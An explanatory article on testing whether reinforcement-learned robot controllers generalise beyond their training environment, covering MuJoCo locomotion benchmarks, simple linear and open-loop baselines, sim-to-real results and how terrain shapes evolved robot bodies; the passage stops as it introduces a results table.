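# Testing whether learned robot controllers generalise beyond the environment they were trained in

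## What a score from the training environment measures

A learned robot controller, or policy, is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy over many trials until the robot moves well by some numerical measure. Most of those trials happen in a simulator, a program that computes how a body moves when its motors push on it. Learning can take many millions of steps, and a real robot would wear out or break.

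Researchers usually train these controllers by reinforcement learning. At every time step the controller reads the robot's state and issues a command, the simulator computes the next state, and a reward function written by the designers assigns a number to the step. An episode is one run from a starting pose to a stopping point. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the algorithm changes the controller to raise the average return. Researchers then publish that average as the controller's score.

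A score from the training environment is evidence of how well the controller works in that environment. Readers often want to know whether it would still work on other ground, with a heavier body or with noisy sensors. That ability is called generalisation, and the published scores for the most widely used walking and running tasks give little direct information about it.

### Five bodies on a flat floor

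The standard tasks come from the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium library and run on the MuJoCo physics engine. Five of them (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) reward a simulated body for moving forward over a flat floor that never changes.

Hopper's score is the easiest to break down. The robot has one leg and three motors and moves only in a vertical plane. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, each step earns one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large motor commands. Every episode starts from the same standing pose, with the torso at a height of 1.25 metres and a random shift of at most 0.005 in each position and speed. This range of starting poses and speeds is the initial-state distribution. The episode ends when the torso drops below 0.7 metres or leans more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees),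 and otherwise after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time. The page lists a threshold return of 3,800, which a hopper reaches by averaging about 2.8 metres per second for the full eight seconds.

The Foundation's pages for *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* follow the same plan with other numbers.

| Task | Body | Points per step for staying up | Scale of starting noise | What ends an episode early |
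|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg, moves in a plane | 1 | 0.005 | Torso below 0.7 m, or tilt beyond 0.2 rad |
| Walker2d | Two legs, moves in a plane | 1 | 0.005 | Torso outside 0.8 to 2.0 m, or tilt beyond 1 rad |
| HalfCheetah | Front and back leg, moves in a plane | None | 0.1 | Nothing |
| Ant | Four legs, moves in three dimensions | 1 | 0.1 | Torso outside 0.2 to 1.0 m |
| Humanoid | Two legs and two arms, moves in three dimensions | 5 | 0.01 | Torso outside 1.0 to 2.0 m |

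A fall ends the episode except in HalfCheetah, where the episode continues even if the robot lands on its back. In Humanoid, the bonus for staying up is so large that a robot standing still for all 1,000 steps would collect close to 5,000 points. It would have to run at four metres per second to earn as many points from moving as from not falling.

The controller in these tasks receives no description of the ground. Hopper's eleven inputs are the height and angle of the torso, the angles of three joints, and the velocities of the torso and joints. Ant and Humanoid also include forces on the body as inputs. A controller that senses only its own body is called blind.

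In *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the suite's maintainers at the Farama Foundation date the robot models to around 2012, describe them as unrealistic compared with actual robots, and estimate that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used the tasks. They add that two common learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC, can solve even the hardest tasks. Controllers much simpler than a neural network also do well on several. The tasks were still in use in October 2026, when *CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new way to keep a controller exploring while it learns and scored it on all five by average return over five runs. On Ant, the method raised the return of one existing algorithm from −24 to 1,425, but a full episode without a fall accounts for 1,000 of that.

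### Training score and test score

Researchers in supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that fits a predictor to labelled examples, don't accept a score from the training data. They set some examples aside, fit the predictor to the rest, and report its error on the ones they set aside. Reinforcement learning has often worked differently. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the MuJoCo tasks and the Atari video games both evaluate a controller in the same environment that trained it. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) attributes this practice to the difficulty of training. For years researchers were trying to find out whether an algorithm could learn to walk at all, and a training score was good enough for that.

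Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, carried the split over to controllers. Their starting point was that a simulator is a fixed program, so the only variety in it comes from the random seed, the number that sets off the random-number generator. In the MuJoCo tasks the seed determines the starting state, and everything after that follows from the controller's commands. They therefore divided the seeds. The controller learns from episodes that begin at *N* training seeds, and they then run it from *M* test seeds that it has not met. The generalisation gap is

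$$\text{gap} = \frac{G(a_1)+\dots+G(a_N)}{N} - \frac{G(b_1)+\dots+G(b_M)}{M}$$

The *a*'s are the starting states from the *N* training seeds, the *b*'s are those from the *M* test seeds, and *G* is the controller's return in one episode from a given start. The gap is the average return on the training starts minus the average return on the test starts. A large positive gap means that the controller has overfitted, or learned the particular episodes it practised on. Zhang and colleagues used 100 test seeds throughout.

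The gap between training and test returns is not enough to judge a controller. As Kirk and colleagues note, a controller that acts at random does equally badly in both environments, so its gap is zero. The test environments may also happen to be easier than the training ones, and a method can shrink the gap by doing worse in training. For these reasons, Kirk and colleagues recommend using the gap alongside the test return.

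### What changes between training and test

The formula does not specify the test worlds, and the meaning of a small gap depends heavily on which ones are used. It helps to distinguish three tests, all of them zero-shot, meaning that the controller gets no further training in the test world.

A test with a new seed changes only the random draw. In Walker2d, the floor, body and physics stay the same, and the starting pose differs by up to 0.005.

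Testing a controller on new draws from its training range requires that it was trained in varied environments. In Procgen, a suite of generated video games that Kirk and colleagues describe, the standard protocol trains on 200 levels and then scores on the full distribution of levels. A robotics equivalent could vary body mass. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) does this in training, using ten versions of Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah with masses from 0.5 to 2.5 times the original. It reports returns on those same ten versions, which suits a comparison of training methods but doesn't measure performance at new masses. To measure that, someone would have to run the trained controller at masses within the same range that weren't used in training.

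A test outside the training range uses conditions that training could not have produced, such as a body four times as heavy, or stairs and obstacles for a controller trained only on a flat floor. The controller has to extrapolate, and the training procedure does not guarantee that it will succeed.

### The Thrower experiments

Zhang and colleagues measured how many training seeds a controller needs to handle new ones. They trained with PPO, another standard learning algorithm, on two simulated arm tasks. In Reacher, a two-link arm has to touch a target point, and in Thrower, an arm has to throw a ball into a box. The seed sets the position of the target or box, so a new seed here means a new goal.

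The Reacher controller generalised well. The Thrower controller overfitted when trained on only one or two seeds, but from about five seeds onwards it handled goals it had not seen in training. Returns in Thrower are negative, and closer to zero is better. The average return on the 100 test seeds was −101 after training on one seed, −75 after two, −53 after five and only slightly better, at −50, after a hundred.

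They then made the task slightly harder. ThrowerMulti has five boxes in random places instead of one, and an extra input indicates which box counts. Controllers still overfitted with 100 training seeds, and their test returns varied far more from run to run than their training returns did. With a single training seed, the test return rose slowly and then fell, because the controller first learned something general about throwing and then fitted itself to its one practice case. Five seeds were enough for Thrower, so the number of seeds needed evidently depends on the task, and a small added complication can raise it more than twentyfold.

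The paper also changed conditions that the seeds do not control. Stretching the initial-state distribution by a factor of 20 left the score of the controller trained on 100 seeds at −50, and a factor of 100 lowered it to −59. Adding noise of variance 0.2 to the sensor readings lowered the controller's score from −50 to −94, close to what the one-seed controller scored without noise. The controller had done very well on new seeds, but sensor noise, which was absent from training, removed most of the benefit of training on 100 seeds.

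### From new seeds to new ground

None of the Thrower runs involved walking, so they bear on locomotion only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because a new seed changes much less in the locomotion tasks. In Thrower it moves the goal, which the controller has to respond to, whereas in Hopper or Walker2d it shifts the starting pose by only a few thousandths. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* overview attributes the randomness in these environments to noise added to the starting state.

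Current training runs also sample that narrow range very densely. *GR2PO* (2026), which proposes a new learning algorithm, trains for 80 million steps each on Ant and Walker2d. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so the controller trains from at least 80,000 starts for each task. Running the finished controller from another hundred starts nearly repeats the training, so one should expect a gap near zero. Yamani, Xing and colleagues (2026) build a method on this narrowness in *Repetition as Reinforcement*. When an episode goes well, they replay its exact motor commands from new starting states, reasoning that the new episodes will stay close to the good one.

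The floor is the same in every episode, whatever the seed. A new-seed test therefore cannot distinguish a controller that would cope with a slope from one that would fall on it, since both can have a gap of zero. The controller may also learn things that are true only on flat ground. For example, Hopper's first input is the vertical coordinate of its torso, which on a level floor gives the torso's height above the ground. On a rising slope, the coordinate increases although the robot stands no taller. The rule for ending episodes also assumes a level floor. A Walker2d that walked up a gentle hill would pass the upper limit of 2.0 metres on its torso's vertical coordinate after gaining about 0.75 metres, and the simulator would stop the episode as though it had fallen. Some flat-trained controllers do well elsewhere, but finding out which ones do requires testing them on other ground.

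Zhao and colleagues tested changes other than ground on Walker2d, one of the locomotion bodies. They trained controllers with PPO in the ordinary way, then altered mass, wind, friction and gravity together at test time. The average return fell from 3,725 with no change to 3,229 under moderate changes and 2,462 under larger ones, a loss of about a third. Random noise on the motor commands did more damage, cutting the return from 3,679 to 920. Training in varied environments did not help in this case. Those controllers scored 2,985 under the moderate changes and 2,468 under the larger ones.

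The same paper tested whether controllers with higher training scores are more robust. Across seven variants of PPO, it correlated training return with a robustness score that sums the test return over increasing disturbances. It did this for five tasks and four types of disturbance, and 18 of the 20 correlations were negative. The correlation was −0.95 on HalfCheetah with sensor noise and −0.42 on Walker2d with altered physics. These individual figures are rough because each is based on only seven data points, all from versions of one algorithm. But choosing by training score would mostly have picked less robust variants than choosing at random.

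### What "overstate" means here

A training-environment score can overstate generalisation and still be correct. If a paper reports an average return of 4,000 on Walker2d over five runs, the controllers did collect about 4,000 points on average in that environment. The error comes when someone concludes that a controller walks well, though it has only been shown to earn 4,000 points on a particular floor, with a particular body, from particular starting poses. Someone might similarly conclude that an algorithm produces better walkers when it has only been shown to learn Walker2d faster.

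Ding and colleagues, for instance, claim an improvement on five named MuJoCo tasks and four manipulation tasks, and their scores are the right kind of evidence for that claim. The same scores do not show that their method makes legged robots more capable in general.

The Foundation's change log for Walker2d shows how specific a test environment can be. In versions 2 to 4 of the task, the left foot had a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Version 5 made them equal. Ding and colleagues used version 4. A controller that scores well in that version has learned to walk with one foot more slippery than the other, and its score does not show whether it could walk with feet of equal friction.

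## Checking the benchmark with deliberately simple controllers

An evaluator can use the existing task to check whether a benchmark measures the skill people assume it measures. The easiest first step is to run the simplest controllers available and see whether they score much lower than the elaborate ones. If a controller without sensors does as well as a large neural network, a high score is no evidence that the network uses its sensors to keep its balance. Researchers ran this check on the MuJoCo locomotion tasks in 2017, 2018 and 2023, using simpler methods each time. Others have since tried it on robot arms.

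### Doing nothing

The simplest controller stands still and collects the bonus that some tasks give for not falling. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) found that their training method kept settling on controllers that stood motionless for a thousand steps, because early attempts at walking end in a fall and lose the bonus. They subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for the final scores. *Code to Control* (2026), which tests controllers written as program code, warns that a controller can earn a substantial return in Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid while hardly moving. HalfCheetah has no such bonus, so its return is a better sign of forward motion.

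Idle controllers can also score on tasks that have no survival bonus. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026) ran a simulated task in which a robot arm must pick up a box and place it inside a circle within 15 seconds. In five of the 200 test scenarios, the box starts directly above the circle, and the simulator records a success after about 0.3 seconds with both arms stationary. A controller that does nothing scores 2.5%, which matters when real success rates are low. One of their trained controllers succeeded in 2.6% of the other 195 scenarios, and counting those five successes would have nearly doubled its score to 5%.

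### Linear controllers

A linear controller multiplies each sensor reading by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get each motor command:

$$a = Ws + b$$

Here *s* is the list of sensor readings, *a* the list of motor commands, *W* a table of weights and *b* a list of constants. For Hopper, which has eleven sensor readings and three motors, *W* and *b* contain 36 numbers in total, while a neural network usually has thousands.

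Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained such controllers on six MuJoCo tasks. In the sixth, Swimmer, a jointed chain has to propel itself through a fluid. They also trained a slightly richer kind of controller, the radial-basis or RBF policy, which passes the readings through sine functions with fixed random settings and learns a linear controller on the outputs. They compared the results with published scores for neural networks trained with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO.

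| Task | Linear | RBF | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear controller scored within 1% of the network on Humanoid and within 7% on Walker2d, and the RBF controller outscored the network on every task except Ant. The network scores came from a public results page, not matched runs, though Rajeswaran and colleagues report that networks they trained reached similar levels.

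Mania and colleagues kept the linear controller and simplified the training as well. Their method starts with all weights at zero. It picks a random direction in which to change the weights, runs one episode with a small step in that direction and one with the same step in the opposite direction, and moves the weights towards whichever did better, in proportion to the difference in return. Averaged over *N* directions, the update is

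$$M_{j+1} = M_j + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[r(M_j+\nu\delta_k) - r(M_j-\nu\delta_k)\right]\delta_k$$

*M* is the table of weights, the *δ*'s are the random directions, *ν* is the size of the trial step, *α* sets the size of the update, and *r* is the return of one episode. Three refinements made the method work on all six tasks: scaling the update by the spread of the returns, rescaling the sensor readings to a common range, and ignoring the least promising directions. The best linear controllers scored 11,389 on Walker2d and 11,600 on Humanoid. The Humanoid score was higher than any the authors knew of at the time.

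Those are the best results over many settings and three random seeds. When Mania and colleagues repeated the training with 100 seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on Walker2d. In some Humanoid runs, the trained body hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

The benchmark did separate simple from elaborate methods by how much training they needed. After a million steps on Walker2d, random search had reached 894 points, against roughly 3,500 for PPO. Even after ten million steps on HalfCheetah, it had reached only 5,024, against about 11,500 for SAC. A linear controller can represent a high-scoring gait on all of these tasks, but an algorithm may take much longer to find it.

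### Pushing the walkers

Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested their high-scoring controllers outside the usual episode. Their walker moved very well when it started upright and close to its normal stride, but after a small push it fell over and could not get up. The swimmer could not turn back when they changed its heading. They attributed these failures to the narrow initial-state distribution. A controller that always starts in nearly the same pose visits only a narrow range of states around one gait, so it does not learn what to do elsewhere.

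They then redesigned the tasks. Some walkers began the episode lying on the ground, so the controller had to learn to get up as well as walk. The swimmer and the ant began with random headings. They also removed the rule that ends an episode after a fall, rewrote the reward to favour the right torso height, and made some bodies heavier or weaker.

To measure robustness, they applied a force to the hopper and the walker for half a second along the direction of travel, and turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees. No controller had met these disturbances in training. They compared three training setups: the usual narrow starts with the rule that ends an episode after a fall, the same starts without that rule, and varied starts without it. Controllers trained on varied starts travelled furthest. Removing the rule can't explain this result alone, because one of the groups trained on narrow starts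 also lacked it.

The walkers of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, gained almost nothing from training with varied physics. One plausible reason is that a controller that has practised getting up from the floor can use that skill after any fall, whereas practice with a heavier torso teaches a narrower skill. Besides starting states, designers can vary the ground, and other researchers have done so, for instance by training on hurdles.

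The redesigned walker task also separated the controllers better than the original had. The RBF controller with 500 sine functions scored highest, followed by the neural network, so even the harder task didn't require a neural network. The linear controller could get up and move forward, but it never learned to walk efficiently. It had nearly matched the others on the standard task partly because that task required so little.

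### Oscillators without sensors

An open-loop controller plays a fixed motion and ignores its sensors. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, built one from oscillators, one for each joint:

$$q_i(t) = b_i + a_i \sin\left(\varphi_i + \theta_i(t)\right)$$

The target angle *q* of joint *i* at time *t* follows a sine wave with amplitude *a*, offset *b* and phase shift *φ*. The phase *θ* advances at one speed while the sine is positive, which corresponds to swinging the leg, and at another during the other half of the cycle, which corresponds to standing on it. All joints share these two speeds, and the phase shifts determine which joints move together.

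The controller has about a dozen adjustable numbers. Hopper needs seven: three amplitudes, two phase shifts (the third is zero by convention) and two speeds. A search algorithm called CMA-ES tries batches of settings and moves towards those with the highest episode return. On HalfCheetah, this search took two minutes on an ordinary processor, while SAC took 30 minutes on a graphics card.

The only remaining feedback is a small loop at each motor that compares the joint's actual angle with the desired one and computes the torque. Raffin and colleagues count this loop as part of the robot, since real robots usually accept position commands. The oscillators receive no information about the robot's height, tilt, speed or contact with the ground.

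They trained each learning algorithm for a million steps and repeated every experiment ten times. The average returns were as follows.

| Task | SAC | PPO | Oscillators, same budget | Oscillators, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 356 | 357 |
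| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

Overall, across the five tasks, the oscillators performed about as well as PPO and clearly worse than SAC, which scored two to four times as high as the oscillators on every task except Swimmer. The published PPO results for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including the standard error, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.

The parity with PPO is not very impressive, because a million steps is a short run for PPO and its 796 on Ant is less than the 1,000 points available for staying up. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) reports similar trouble, with PPO stuck at low returns on Hopper and Walker2d. Most of the oscillators' 1,235 on Ant could also come from the survival bonus. HalfCheetah gives the clearest evidence because it has no such bonus. There, 2,400 points over 1,000 steps means an average speed of at least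 2.4 metres per second, so a controller that senses nothing about its own balance can make that body run.

Raffin and colleagues then added noise to the first sensor reading, replaced a reading with zero, or fixed it at a large constant value. SAC's score fell quickly in these tests, while ARS (the random search of Mania and colleagues) and PPO lost less. The oscillators lost nothing because they don't read the sensors. A version of SAC trained with noise on the first reading learned to ignore that reading and still scored well, so the ordinary SAC controller had come to depend on an input it didn't need. Random pushes of 5 newtons, about 50 per episode, did lower the oscillators' score.

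A related check, which needs no new controller, is to record the motor commands from a good episode of the learned controller and play them back from a fresh start without sensor input. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) describes this check for a physical experiment in which a controller learned to increase the drag of a fluid flow. Playback matched the live controller's average performance under stable conditions, although the researchers caution that this does not show feedback to be irrelevant. In *Autonomous Droplet Navigation via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers played back 404 commands that had steered a droplet along an L-shaped path. The droplet followed the first straight stretch but stopped at the corner, so this task requires feedback.

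### A simulated winner on a real robot

The oscillators did best on a real robot. Raffin and colleagues trained SAC and the oscillators in simulation to make a cat-sized, four-legged robot go forward as fast as possible. The robot has eight joints, with a spring between each motor and the leg segment it moves. The simulation included the springs but left out the dynamics of the motors. They trained each method for a million steps, then ran the finished controllers on the real robot for ten episodes.

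In simulation, SAC reached 0.81 metres per second and the oscillators 0.55. On the real robot, SAC reached only 0.04 and the oscillators 0.36, the fastest walking gait anyone had recorded for that machine. Choosing by simulated speed would have favoured the controller that was nine times slower on the real robot.

The cause was visible in the motor commands. SAC had learned to change them rapidly, and the simulated motors could follow them but the real motors could not. The search over sine waves could not find such a solution, because a sine wave is smooth whatever its settings. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) applies the same idea to a robotic fish, but with a learned controller that sets six parameters of a smooth periodic signal. The signal has a fixed maximum frequency, so the controller cannot make the tail flutter rapidly.

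Raffin and colleagues tested only one robot, and they deliberately trained SAC without special reward terms or domain randomisation (varying physics settings such as friction and mass during training), the usual means of getting a learned controller to work on hardware. Without those precautions, a higher speed in one simulator was a poor predictor of speed on the real robot, but the experiment doesn't show that SAC cannot transfer.

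Raffin and colleagues suggest combining oscillators with learned controllers rather than replacing the learned controllers, since an open-loop controller can't recover from a fall. In *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Adaptive Multi-Task Control for Bipedal Soccer Robots* (2026), an oscillator supplies the basic gait and a neural network adds corrections to each joint. Training can also produce this split between rhythm and correction without a built-in oscillator. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026), a network with memory, trained with PPO, became a rhythm generator. It kept up the gait without sensory confirmation and used the robot's motion sensor to adjust for balance.

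### What a good score from a simple controller proves

If a controller that lacks an ability reaches a certain score on a task, then reaching that score doesn't require the ability. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, turn this into a rule that a score is evidence of an ability only if every controller that reaches a comparable score has the ability. Taken literally, the rule is too strict, since a score could still be weak evidence if controllers with the ability reached it more often than controllers without it. But once someone has built a controller that reaches the score without the ability, the score alone can't show whether another controller has it.

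Jiang and colleagues applied the rule to five benchmarks for robot arms that follow written instructions. They built a small model of about 90 million parameters that receives the task's index number instead of the instruction. On LIBERO, a benchmark that 79 papers reported on in March 2026 alone, this model came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of four task sets, and scored 92.4% against 98.8% on the fourth. Jiang and colleagues tuned the model for each set and reported its best checkpoint, which somewhat inflates its scores. The same model scored 18.8% on RoboCasa, where the best result was 79.2%, and 60.4% against 95.8% on the easier setting of RoboTwin 2.0. The check can therefore provide evidence for a benchmark as well as against it, at least regarding the shortcut this model uses.

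The elaborate controllers may still be capable. Jiang and colleagues compare the situation to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answers. Some of the people who pass are still good drivers. Likewise, neural networks may still walk well, but a score of 5,594 on Walker2d doesn't prove that they can do anything a linear controller can't. SAC's score of 10,538 on HalfCheetah, four times the oscillators' score, does reflect something the oscillators could not do.

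The advantage of an elaborate method may also appear only on harder ground. *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2025) compares a standard controller for a two-legged robot with a version that includes learned components. The standard controller, which plans a short way ahead using a model of the robot's body, climbed 10-centimetre stairs in 1% of trials, and the gap between the two widened as the steps got higher.

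Both the simple and the elaborate controllers need proper tuning, or the comparison will mislead. A badly tuned simple controller makes a benchmark look more demanding than it is. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) found this in *Leveling the Playing Field*, a study of drones that follow a path. Earlier studies had optimised the learned controller for the exact task and given it the upcoming path, while the classical controller often had neither advantage. When Kunapuli and colleagues automatically tuned the classical controller's eight settings for the same objective and gave it the same information about the path, most of the learned controller's lead disappeared. The classical controller was more accurate once it had settled on the path, and the learned one recovered faster from a disturbance. The opposite mistake is to run the elaborate method for too short a time, and PPO's weak results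 in the oscillator study may be an example.

### When the task exists only to compare algorithms

Many researchers would answer that this doesn't matter, because nobody intends to use a simulated hopper. The tasks exist to compare learning algorithms, and a task can rank algorithms fairly even if a linear controller solves it. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) distinguish an engineer who simulates a specific robot to get a controller for it from a benchmark user who wants to know whether a method for producing controllers is good.

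The defence is valid but limited. Random search and PPO needed very different amounts of training on Walker2d, which is a real difference between the algorithms even though both can produce a good walker there. However, anyone who cares about the algorithm presumably wants it to do well on other tasks too, so the ranking has to hold beyond Walker2d.

Voelcker and colleagues tested this on two versions of Hopper. The DeepMind Control Suite version has one more joint than the Gym version, gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and does not end the episode early after a fall. They trained SAC and two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, MBPO and ALM, with 30 seeds each. The two model-based algorithms did at least as well as SAC on the Gym hopper, but got no reward on the DeepMind hopper, where SAC made some progress. Switching off the early ending in the Gym version made MBPO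 worse but barely changed SAC or ALM, so the early ending does not explain the whole reversal. A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, which trains without any reward, learned a variety of hops in the Gym version but learned to fall into different static poses in the DeepMind version.

The algorithm defence therefore holds for claims about learning speed or return on the named tasks. It holds for wider claims only if the algorithms rank the same on tasks that the researchers did not use for tuning. Mania and colleagues similarly describe a simulated task as one instance of a problem, and advise tuning on some instances and evaluating on others, with many seeds.

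Printing the simple controller's score next to the others also makes them easier to judge. On Ant, Ding and colleagues reached 1,425, while the oscillators scored 1,235 and 2,130 without any information about whether the robot was upright.

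## What flat ground leaves untested in a robot's body and behaviour

In the locomotion tasks discussed so far, designers supplied the body and the algorithm learned only to move it. Co-design instead uses a search to optimise the robot's body and controller together. The search may add limbs, lengthen them or move the joints, and it scores each candidate body by how well a controller can drive it. Co-design makes a weak benchmark easier to recognise, because the search tends to settle on a simple body if one scores well.

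Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization*, write that flat-ground locomotion poses "limited structural or behavioral challenge". A task poses a structural challenge if a high score requires a capable body or a capable controller architecture (the way its network is organised), and a behavioural challenge if it demands skills beyond repeating one gait, such as climbing a step or steering an object.

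### The bodies that win on a flat floor

Li, Kong and Kriegman (2024), in *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots*, evolved simulated robots with soft tissue around a jointed skeleton. In each generation they sampled 64 designs, trained one neural network to control them all, and scored each design by how far it travelled. CMA-ES, the algorithm that tuned the oscillators in the open-loop study, then shifted the sampling towards the best designs.

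On perfectly flat ground, this process produced snake-like bodies with two joints, the fewest Li and colleagues allowed. They ran the search for 100 generations to see whether legs would appear, and none did. They suggest that such bodies are easier to control. They also describe them as a local optimum, so the search may have missed a better body for flat ground.

The same search produced other bodies when the task changed. With small potholes in the ground, the best designs were longer and had broad feet, which pushed and pulled against the walls of the holes. On a slope, the best designs were only slightly more complex than the snakes. In a fourth task the floor stayed flat, but the reward fell when more of the body came within 5 centimetres of the ground, and the best design walked on legs. The snakes therefore came from combining a flat floor with a reward for distance alone, which is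 roughly what the standard running tasks do.

Li and colleagues ran only two trials per task, but a larger experiment supports their finding. In *The Effects of the Environment and Linear Actuators on Robot Morphologies*, Oud (2022) evolved robots made of up to ten modules, using populations of 100 over 300 generations. The experiment included 20 runs on a plain surface and 20 on one with small hills. The two groups differed significantly on all eight measures of body shape, which included symmetry, size and number of limbs. Most of the best robots from the plain surface looked like snakes. Those from the hilly surface were more varied and tended to grab the hills with their limbs.

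However, Oud recounts an earlier experiment by Miras and colleagues in which similar snakes evolved both on plain ground and among obstacles, and further investigation traced them to a bias in how the algorithm encoded and varied the bodies. Anyone who finds snakes on flat ground should therefore check whether the same search produces them on other terrain too. Li and colleagues and Oud both did this in effect, since their searches found other shapes on other ground.

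### Whether the bodies are worse or only different

A snake may be the right body for a flat floor. Showing that selection on flat ground has a drawback requires testing the resulting bodies on other tasks. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) did this in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, after evolving bodies in three environments. The first was flat, and the second had hills, steps and rubble, arranged differently in every episode. The third and hardest had the same varied terrain, but the robot also had to push a box to a target.

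Each evolutionary run trained about 4,000 bodies, with 5 million steps per body. A new body was a mutated copy of a successful parent, but its controller started from scratch. Bodies from flat ground often had widely spaced limbs and moved by falling forward. Those from varied terrain were longer and lower, and often had two front limbs where a flat-ground body had one. The box-pushing environment produced arms that reached forward like pincers. All three groups had about 16 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements), so the flat-ground bodies were not simpler by that count.

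Gupta and colleagues then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new controllers for them on eight other tasks, with five random seeds per body. Since every controller started from scratch, differences in the results came from the bodies. The bodies evolved with the box did better than the flat-ground bodies on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from varied terrain without the box beat the flat-ground bodies on five of the six tasks that tested agility and stability, but did about as well on the two manipulation tasks. The differences grew when each controller had only a fifth of the training. Controllers for the flat-ground bodies could learn many of the tasks, but they needed more training.

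Some of the test tasks, such as an obstacle course, an incline and pushing a box uphill, resembled the harder environments. This gave bodies from varied terrain an advantage they might not have had on wholly unrelated tasks, but a designer who selects on flat ground gets no information about that advantage. Two other results offer a partial explanation for it. More of the bodies from the two harder environments were passively stable, and bodies evolved with the box used less energy per unit of mass on the new tasks, although Gupta and colleagues had selected for neither property.

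### Methods that look equal on flat ground

A benchmark that makes few demands on the body can also hide differences between controllers. *ECo-MoE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single shared network of Li and colleagues with four smaller networks, called experts. Another component uses the code describing a robot's body to set the weight of each expert's commands, so different bodies can use different mixtures. The new controller had 2.39 million adjustable numbers and the old one had 2.56 million, so any gain would not come from greater size.

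Wang and colleagues ran five evolutionary trials with each controller on three of Li and colleagues' tasks. On flat ground the two controllers did not differ significantly. On the task that rewards staying upright, robots evolved with the modular controller were significantly fitter, and they also did better on potholes. Wang and colleagues explain that on flat ground the whole population converged on nearly the same snake-like body, which left the experts with nothing to specialise in. Five trials could miss a small difference on flat ground, but they were enough to show a difference on the other two tasks. Tests on flat ground alone would have given a researcher no reason to keep the modular design.

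Learning can look unnecessary for the same reason. de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2024), in *More complex environments may be required to discover benefits of lifetime learning*, evolved modular robots on flat ground and on a course with a 0.35-metre-high hill every two metres. Some robots had 30 or 50 attempts to tune their controller before the final score, while others had a single attempt with random settings. The robots without learning evolved for many more generations, so that every group used the same total number of simulated trials.

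After 100,000 trials on flat ground, the groups were nearly equal. On the hills, the robots that learned did significantly better (p < 0.01 for 30 attempts and p < 0.05 for 50). De Bruin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the robots without learning, because those robots drew new random settings instead of inheriting good ones from their parents. Inheritance might narrow the gap on the hills, but it would not alter the flat-ground result, where selection among bodies was enough without anyone tuning the controllers.

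Oud similarly found no significant difference in performance on plain ground (p = 0.85) after adding a new module, a muscle-like actuator that pushes and pulls in a straight line. The simulator could not handle the module on the rough surface, so Oud could not test whether it would help there. In a snake-like body, replacing a hinge with the new actuator barely changed how the robot moved.

### Why one co-design study added stairs and a box

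Dai and colleagues were proposing a new co-design algorithm. Earlier methods usually adjust the body as if the controller would stay the same, although the controller will adapt to the new body. Dai and colleagues instead treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates how a follower will respond. The body designer is the leader and the controller is the follower. The direction in which to change the body is then

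$$\nabla_{\theta^L} J^L + \left(\nabla_{\theta^L}\theta^F_*\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^F} J^L$$

*J* is the leader's objective, *θ*ᴸ and *θ*ꟳ are the settings of the body designer and the controller, and the star marks the controller's best response. The first term is the direct effect of changing the body. The second term, which the earlier method BodyGen leaves out, is the effect of the controller adapting to that change. The two methods otherwise share the same networks.

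The experiments use six tasks from BodyGen, most of them on flat ground, and three new ones. In two of the new tasks, the robot climbs stairs with steps 0.4 or 0.8 units high. In the third, Pusher, it pushes a cube with one-metre sides. The reason given for adding these tasks is that flat-ground benchmarks leave out movements that do not repeat, managing contacts, and limbs that do different jobs. The table gives the average return over seven runs for six of the nine tasks.

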